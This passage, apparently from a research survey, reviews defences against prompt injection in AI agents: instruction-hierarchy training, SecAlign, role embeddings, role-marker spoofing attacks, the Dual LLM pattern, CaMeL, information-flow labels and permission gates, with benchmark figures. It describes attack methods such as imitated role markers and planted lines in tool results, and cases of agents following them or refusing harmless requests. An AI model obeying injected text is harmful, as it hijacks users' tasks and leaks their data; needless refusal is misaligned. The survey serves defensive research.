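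Agent Security Bench, another common benchmark, inflates its attack success rates. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, the success rate without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Repeating the user's request had made no difference on the original version, but this is weak evidence against repetition as a defence, because most of the "attacks" there didn't depend on the injected text.

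The hardened prompt in *INFUSE* and the parsing method of Yu and colleagues have been tested only against fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker could get around the hardened prompt by presenting an action as part of the bracketed task, or around the parsing method by planting a false but correctly formatted address.

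## Separating instructions from data inside the model

A developer can also change the model itself so that it follows the user's request and treats tool results as data. The developer can train it on examples of conflicting instructions, or mark the source of every token in the vectors the model computes. If either method worked perfectly, an injection's position would no longer matter.

### Training a model to rank its sources

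*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to respect this ranking, using two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across several roles and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked ones.

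The examples of indirect injection came from web browsing. The researchers trained a second model to write instructions that confused the first, inserted these into search results, and kept the correct answer unchanged. They assumed that a model should ignore every instruction in a tool result. Training improved defence against system prompt extraction by 63%, but the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

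Later work refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five levels and treats a violation at the top as more serious than one at the bottom. OpenAI's own successor comes from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, who define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with all possible replies and goes through the roles from highest to lowest, keeping only the replies that satisfy each role's instructions. If that would leave no reply at all, it skips the role:

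Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy role i, and Bᵢ is the set still allowed after that role. In the library example, the operator policy leaves only replies in English, and the user's request leaves only English lists of events. No such list is in French, so the procedure skips the planted line wherever it appears.

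Without the operator's rule about English, though, a French list would follow both the user's request and the newsletter's instruction, so the procedure would allow the injection. Wallace and colleagues' stricter assumption would rule it out. This difference matters for attacks like AgentDojo's, which don't contradict the user's request.

Each training task in IH-Challenge has a high-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it. An attacker model writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the model in training, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training earns a reward when its reply passes the check. Some tasks are harmless requests that only look forbidden, and the model fails those if it refuses. According to OpenAI, the model replies directly after the lower-ranked message, so the attack is in the newest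 message during training.

| Test | GPT-5 mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance in OpenAI's internal injection tests | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Success rate of human attackers who could revise their text | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The perfect score was measured on a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

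Guo and colleagues report results by role and type of attack, not by position, but one of their tests gives indirect evidence about position. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one made the original GPT-5 mini more robust and slightly less capable. On the trained model, defences of this kind improved robustness little and reduced capability more. Training may have removed an advantage of coming last, but the trained model also had fewer failures left to prevent.

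OpenAI's ranking also includes a recency rule. When two instructions of equal authority conflict, the later one replaces the earlier, according to the same paper's instructions for a monitoring model. This is sensible when users change their minds, but if a model mistakes an injection for a user message, following the rule means preferring the injection to the real request.

### Training injections at the end of the data

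*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) divides the input more simply, into one trusted instruction and one piece of untrusted data. It builds on StruQ, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Both methods separate the two parts with reserved delimiters and train the model on injected examples. To make an example, the researchers take an ordinary instruction with its data and usually just add an instruction from another example to the end of the data.

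StruQ trains the model to give the right answer, y₊, to the injected input x:

StruQ loss = −log p(y₊ | x)

SecAlign also trains it away from y₋, the answer to the injection:

SecAlign loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)) − log(p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x))])

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest attacks, which a program optimised against each model, succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

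The researchers also varied where the injection appeared, using a benchmark of about 9,100 examples, each with a different injected task. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B.

| Place in the data | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.7% | 2.1% | 11.0% |
| Middle | 39.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| End | 64.0% | 0.1% | 6.5% |

Without a defence, an injection's odds of success were about 1.5 times as high at the end as at the start. With SecAlign, the odds at the end were a little over half those at the start, because training on injections at the end had reversed the attacker's advantage there. This is strong evidence that training can change a position effect, although it comes from one small model that answered questions without running a tool loop. Injections succeeded even less often with StruQ, but its model also often failed to answer the real request.

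Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that putting the training injections at the end taught Llama 3.3 70B to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request follows several instructions in the system message, so the model sometimes returned an empty reply. Without an attack, it completed only 15.5% of its tasks, down from 59.8% before training. No attack succeeded, but this is weak evidence of a good defense because the model completed so few tasks even when it wasn't attacked.

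The researchers then put the injection at the start of the data in 45% of the training examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, the injection imitated extra turns of conversation and also came at the end. With this change, the model completed 84.5% of its tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% before any defensive training. The gain in completed tasks over the original model is specific to this version of Llama, which had often failed to produce a valid tool call or had repeated calls in a loop.

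Resistance also extended to positions not in the training data. When the researchers hid between two and ten injections in news articles, attack success fell from 52.9% to zero. In their main results, the researchers don't compare injections at the start with injections at the end.

The method worked on other large models too. On AgentDojo, it lowered attack success from 26.7% to 2.2% on Qwen 3.6 27B and from 4.9% to 1.2% on the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout. Each model's task completion rate fell by about two percentage points. But on the 70B model, an attack that used the model's internals to search for effective text still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

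### The start of the text as a sign of authority

A model can pass many of these tests without recognising roles. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on data like that of Wallace and colleagues. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers then added a sentence, in either the user's message or the system message, telling it to ignore its constraints. A model that ranks roles should keep refusing when the sentence is in the user's message and comply when it is in the system message. The original model refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second, while the fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to react to suspicious wording, whatever its source.

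To remove this cue, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 2,300 attack-free examples in which the user's message could pass for either data or an instruction. For instance, the system message might contain an instruction to classify a question, and the user's message would be "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

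The models then resisted many attacks, but they partly relied on the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, Llama's replies barely changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to attacks from the online game Tensor Trust, from 33% to 96% for attempts to extract the system prompt and from 33% to 72% for attempts to force a reply of "Access Granted".

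This version had a different weakness. The researchers added general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the key instruction in the system message. In a test where the model had to check the user's text for a password, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the key instruction.

Because the meaning of the added sentences could also have affected the results, Wang and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they inserted blank tokens before the key instruction. In the other, they changed only the key instruction's position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's position. Both changes gradually made the model follow the user's text instead of the key instruction. The second test isolates the effect of position especially well because the wording stayed the same.

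The researchers conclude that the model treated the tokens nearest the start as privileged and everything after them as equal. This matches the finding that gpt-oss-20b reads ordinary text at the start of its context as system text. Such a rule would work poorly for an agent. In the library example, the task line comes after 1,500 tokens of policy and tool descriptions, so it would have no more authority than the newsletters. The shortcut removes the protection that the user's role should provide, though it doesn't specifically favour late text. Wang and colleagues moved only the trusted instruction, not the attack, so their results don't show where an injection works best.

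### A gap in the position IDs

They then used position IDs to strengthen the boundary between roles. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. Their method gives it position k + 1 + d and numbers the rest of the user's message from there. In this example, the system message asks the model to extract verbs, the user's message begins with "Translate", and d is 512:

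| Token | Usual position ID | With the gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Extract" in the system message | 4 | 4 |
| Marker that ends the system message | 8 | 8 |
| Marker that opens the user's message | 9 | 521 |
| "Translate" in the user's message | 12 | 524 |

The distance between "Extract" and "Translate" grows from 8 to 520, while distances within each message stay the same. If the reply's numbering continues from the user's message, the system instruction is also 512 positions farther from the reply, but the user's text is not. With a distance penalty of 1/256 per token, this would cut the system instruction's relative weight by a factor of 7.4. If closeness determined which instruction the model follows, the gap should make it obey the system message less.

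Instead, models fine-tuned with the gap generally resisted attacks better. These figures show the share of attacks each model resisted and come from the original training data, without the swapped examples.

| Attack | Llama, usual IDs | Llama, gap | Gemma, usual IDs | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarise | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
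| Tensor Trust, extract the prompt | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, force a reply | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Gandalf is another online game in which players attack a model. The gap also reduced the harm from text inserted before the key instruction, and accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by one or two percentage points. Training the markers around each message, without a gap, barely changed the results. The experiment had only two roles, whereas an agent's context switches between user, assistant and tool text many times.

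The shortcut could also affect newer training sets. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, made 9,544 examples in which the system message and the user's message each contain an instruction to apply to the other. For example, the system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Instructions appear in both roles, so the type of task doesn't reveal the role. But the system message still comes first, so a model could simply learn to apply the first instruction to the second.

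Chen and colleagues measured the share of its performance that a model kept when instructions conflicted, across four benchmarks that include injections in tool results. Training raised this share by 34.3 percentage points on Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 on Gemma 4 12B. In one case, the original Qwen model tried to run an installer because a README told it to, while the trained one summarised the project and asked first. These gains are large, but researchers would need to move the higher-ranked instruction to tell whether the models learned to recognise roles or order. Chen and colleagues also did not test adaptive attacks.

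### Marking every token

Delimiters mark only the edges of a message, so the model has to work out that a token deep inside a newsletter belongs to a tool result. Architectural methods attach the source to every token instead. Suppose a token starts as the vector e and has become the vector hₗ at layer l:

| Method | Vector for an instruction token | Vector for a data token |
|---|---|---|
| Segment embedding | e + s(instruction) | e + s(data) |
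| ASIDE | e | R × e |
| Intermediate-layer signal | hₗ + sₗ(instruction) | hₗ + sₗ(data) |

Tong Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed instructional segment embedding, in which the model learns one vector for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token with that role. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) also add role signals at intermediate layers, so the network doesn't have to carry them all the way from the input.

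*ASIDE* (2025) instead describes a rotation R that the program applies to the vectors of data tokens and that training does not change. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn moves the vector (3, 1) to (−1, 3). Rotation preserves the length of each vector and the angle between any two data tokens, so the words of a newsletter keep their relations to one another. But the word "answer" has one vector in the user's request and another in the newsletter.

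Unlike RoPE's rotation, ASIDE's depends only on whether a token is an instruction or data. The planted line would therefore get the same rotation at the top of the April newsletter as at the foot, and the attacker couldn't remove it by changing the wording. But the model must still learn to use the rotation, and it could keep using position or style as well. Wang and colleagues' tests, which moved the trusted instruction, would be a good way to check whether it does.

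Role embeddings, position gaps and a newer design with a separate stream for each role have all increased resistance to injections, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. But none of the studies it cites on these methods tested text that imitates another role's markers.

### Text that imitates another role

Imitated role markers are a hard test because training a model to rank roles also encourages it to obey text that seems to come from a high-ranking one. Ordinary training data adds to this tendency. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that assistants in recorded conversations almost always obey the system message, so a model learns to obey that role even without special examples.

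*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) compared plain injections in tool results with the same text placed inside imitations of the model's own role markers, also in tool results. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo.

| Model | Plain text | With imitated markers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
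| Grok 2 | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% |

The average success rate rose from 5.2% to 32.1%, which multiplies the odds of success by almost nine. In the trust region study, moving an injection from the start to the end of a text multiplied the odds of a successful attack on GPT-4o by only 1.6. The models and attacks differ, but imitating a message boundary seems to help an attacker far more than a better position inside the real message. The result for gpt-oss-120b is especially striking because OpenAI had trained it to rank roles.

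Newer models are also vulnerable. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman et al., October 2026) combined imitated markers with text that sounds like a user. Using AgentDojo's office tasks, it compared how often a model carried out the attacker's task when the real user gave the task and when the task came from a tool result.

| Model | Real user asks | Tool result imitates the user | Ratio |
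|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |

Opus 5 treated the imitation much like a real request, although it had followed none of the plain injections in the trust region study's tool-use tests. More imitated conversation came after the imitated request, so the request wasn't the last text in the tool result.

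The attacker in these tests could insert any text without the software altering special characters, which is more freedom than AgentDojo normally allows. With AgentDojo's default format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. With another common format that also altered some characters, it worked on both models, at 83 to 84% of the rate for real requests.

A model could tell who sent a piece of text from the real markers, which are special tokens that text in a tool result can't contain. But models also use simpler cues. When Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a piece of text, misleading content hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitated markers did. GPT-5.4 was misled by content more often.

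Training against one kind of cue gave little protection against the other. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on misleading content, it identified the source correctly in every new test with such content. It still failed every time the text imitated Qwen's own markers, and it was right only 36.2% of the time when the text imitated other markers. A version trained on imitated markers was always right on new imitations and always wrong on misleading content.

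The researchers propose a mitigation that doesn't require correcting the model. The program always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can compare that record with the role a probe infers from the model's internal vectors and raise an alarm when the two don't match. These probes caught every injection in the earlier tests on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, although the researchers had trained them only on conversations of random tokens, which contain no cues from style or meaning.

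The detector uses the highest score of any token in a tool result, so an attacker can't dilute the signal by adding ordinary text before or after the injection. But it catches only text that the model attributes to the wrong role. If the model correctly attributes the planted line about French to the newsletter and follows it anyway, the detector misses it.

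## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

A developer can also build the agent so that the model choosing the actions never reads tool results. An injection in a tool result then never enters that model's context, so a recency effect can't strengthen it.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tool calls and keeps untrusted text in variables.

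Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, which the controller stores as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2 and shows to the user. The privileged model receives only the variable names, not the email or the summary. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only if the controller can check it, as with a choice from a fixed list of categories.

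Willison called this solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. Some later versions let text through on purpose. In the version described in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing agents, the quarantined model summarizes each tool result and the acting model reads the summary. This amounts to cleaning the tool result, and any instruction that survives the summary is again at the end of the acting model's context.

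### CaMeL step by step

Even the strict version doesn't stop every attack. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker without having read the injection.

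Google DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before the agent reads any untrusted text.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
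3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a specified format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

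For the library's request, the program might look like this:

```
march = read_newsletter("March")
april = read_newsletter("April")
events = ask_quarantined_model("List the events in English", march, april)
show_to_user(events)
```

The privileged model's context held only the operator policy, the tool descriptions and the task line when it wrote this program. Even if the planted line had been an instruction to email the membership list to a stranger, the agent could not have followed it, because the program has no step that sends email and the quarantined model can't add one.

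The planted line asks only for French, however, and CaMeL might not stop that. The quarantined model reads the line and writes the list of events, so it could write the list in French. Position could matter again, because in the quarantined model's context the planted line may come after the instruction to list the events. A strict answer format, as in the parsing defence, would limit what the injection could change, but the model could still write the events' titles in French.

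The policy would matter if the user also wanted the list emailed to an organiser whose address is in the April newsletter. The interpreter would tag that address as untrusted and ask the user before sending anything. An attacker who had changed the address would need the user to approve it.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI. They ran 16 tasks three times each without attacks, then added injections. The table counts successful attacks among the runs that finished.

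| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Most of the protection came from writing the plan first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the share of completed tasks by almost half. The margins of error are wide because there were only 16 tasks.

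Planning first can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning.

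Delegation also created a new weakness. In one test where every agent ran CaMeL, the main agent put a summary of job applicants into its written request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its planner read an injection in the summary and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels.

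### Labels on every value

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and restricts where it can go. Under the usual rules, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a value derived from several others is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read all of them may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

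These labels can stop leaks that the two-model pattern allows. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the quarantined model drafts a reply to an outsider's email using the user's private notes. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes, and the agent sends the reply. With labels, the reply is marked private because the notes are, so a policy can block it.

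Labels are hard to implement correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret condition makes the program change it, but not when the condition makes the program leave it unchanged. The unchanged value can reveal just as much about the condition. They built RANDORI in a language with a machine-checked proof that labels follow every value.

FIDES, a Microsoft system, lets the planner open a variable and read the untrusted text inside. The planner's whole context then counts as untrusted, and consequential actions generally need the user's approval. The text's position could again affect what the planner proposes, but an injected action would still need that approval.

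Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES with PRUDENTIA, which shows the planner the labels and lets it ask the user to approve a text. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential action.

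This is also the researchers' reply to complaints that protected agents complete fewer tasks. Earlier tests compared protected agents that could never ask for approval with unprotected agents that never had to. Real products often ask. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools by itself but requests approval for others. But Willison warns that people who see constant requests may start approving everything.

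### Removing old results

An agent can also read untrusted text in a temporary context. The language that Garby and colleagues designed has a "fork" command that copies the conversation, lets the model work in the copy, then discards everything in the copy except the answer. The library agent could read each newsletter in its own fork. The answer would keep its untrusted label and enter the main conversation only if the program put it there.

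Deleting a result after the acting model has read it gives less protection, because the injection is still in the newest message when the model first sees it. Deletion protects only the decisions that come later. In the earlier example, where the model makes 12 decisions after the injection arrives, deleting it after the first decision would lower its overall chance of success from 46% to 5%.

*DRIFT* (2025) describes a component that searches each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request and masks them before the result enters the agent's memory. Like any filter, it has to detect an injection before it can mask it.

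Deletion also fails if the agent has already saved the instruction somewhere else. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested agents that keep notes between sessions. Of six defences, only removing the tool that recalls the notes consistently disrupted the attack. Models that could search the original documents again got around this defence.

### Permission checks outside the model

Another approach lets the model read everything but checks each action before it runs. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act when permission appears only in untrusted text. The agent helps run a computer network. It receives a task and a document, such as a support ticket or log, and proposes one tool call.

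The benchmark, from July 2026, has 130 scenarios. Forty contain no attack, 40 contain blunt orders to ignore the rules, and 40 contain plausible claims, such as a manager's approval or an emergency. In the other 10, someone has really approved a configuration change, and the approval is in a separate record that attackers can't edit. A program called the policy gate allows a change only if the record contains a current approval for the same tool, device and change. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe action, such as fetching logs.

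The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the agent took an unsafe action.

| Defence | Blunt orders | Plausible claims | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Warning before the document | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Warning before, reminder after | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Delimiters | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second model call checks the action | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
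| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Policy gate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gate didn't make the models harder to hijack. It blocked 82.5% of their proposals, the same share that led to unsafe actions without a defence. Its perfect score follows largely from the design, because no attacker could create a valid record. The runs with an approved change are more informative. The gate allowed the change in all 30, while the blanket ban blocked it every time. The ban also didn't stop requests for sensitive maps of the network.

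When the model had already received a warning, adding a trusted reminder after the document lowered the rate of unsafe actions by only about four points. However, the document was part of the initial prompt, and each test ended after one proposed action. Shayoni and colleagues leave injections that arrive through an earlier tool call to future work.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) combines permission checks with hiding data from the model. The model receives a reference number and a short summary instead of the full tool result. A separate program approves one exact request, and changing the recipient afterwards cancels the approval. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, this lowered attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%. It also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70.1% to 60.8%.

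The summaries cut each text field off at 512 characters. If the April newsletter were one such field, its planted line would be removed, but the same line in the opening sentence might survive. An attacker would then do better to plant the line at the start of the text than at the end.

Permission checks can also be part of the programming language. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, in which the agent writes its actions as code. A compiler rejects any code that would use access the agent doesn't have or leak classified data. The model can still read an injection and try to follow it, but according to Garby and colleagues, TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo.

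*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw on a real server with live email and chat accounts. Attacks succeeded 10.7 to 29.6% of the time, depending on the model. Input filters and permission checks together stopped every attack tested on GPT-5.3-Codex and interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls in harmless tasks. The researchers tailored this defence to their benchmark, so it may do worse elsewhere.

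### False values and tasks that depend on the text

None of these designs can verify that the data is true. In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The payment was possible because RANDORI can decide to trust a source before reading it. Without that option, it blocked the attack, but the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 75.0% to 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus.

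A false value can also change which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes steps in advance for many possible situations. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included steps for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

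Foerster and colleagues reply that the attacker can use only actions already in the plan, and that many computer tasks are predictable enough to plan in advance. Even so, of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without this protection, the protected agent completed only 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts.

For some requests, the planner can decide little in advance because the actions depend on untrusted text. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With CaMeL's policies off, the planner twice wrote a program that could carry out whatever instruction the file contained, which allowed an injection to succeed. The program kept the untrusted text out of the planner's context, but its actions still depended on that text.

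These designs also depend on a developer to build them. Willison notes that they don't help users who combine tools from different sources themselves. He advises those users never to give one agent private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out together.
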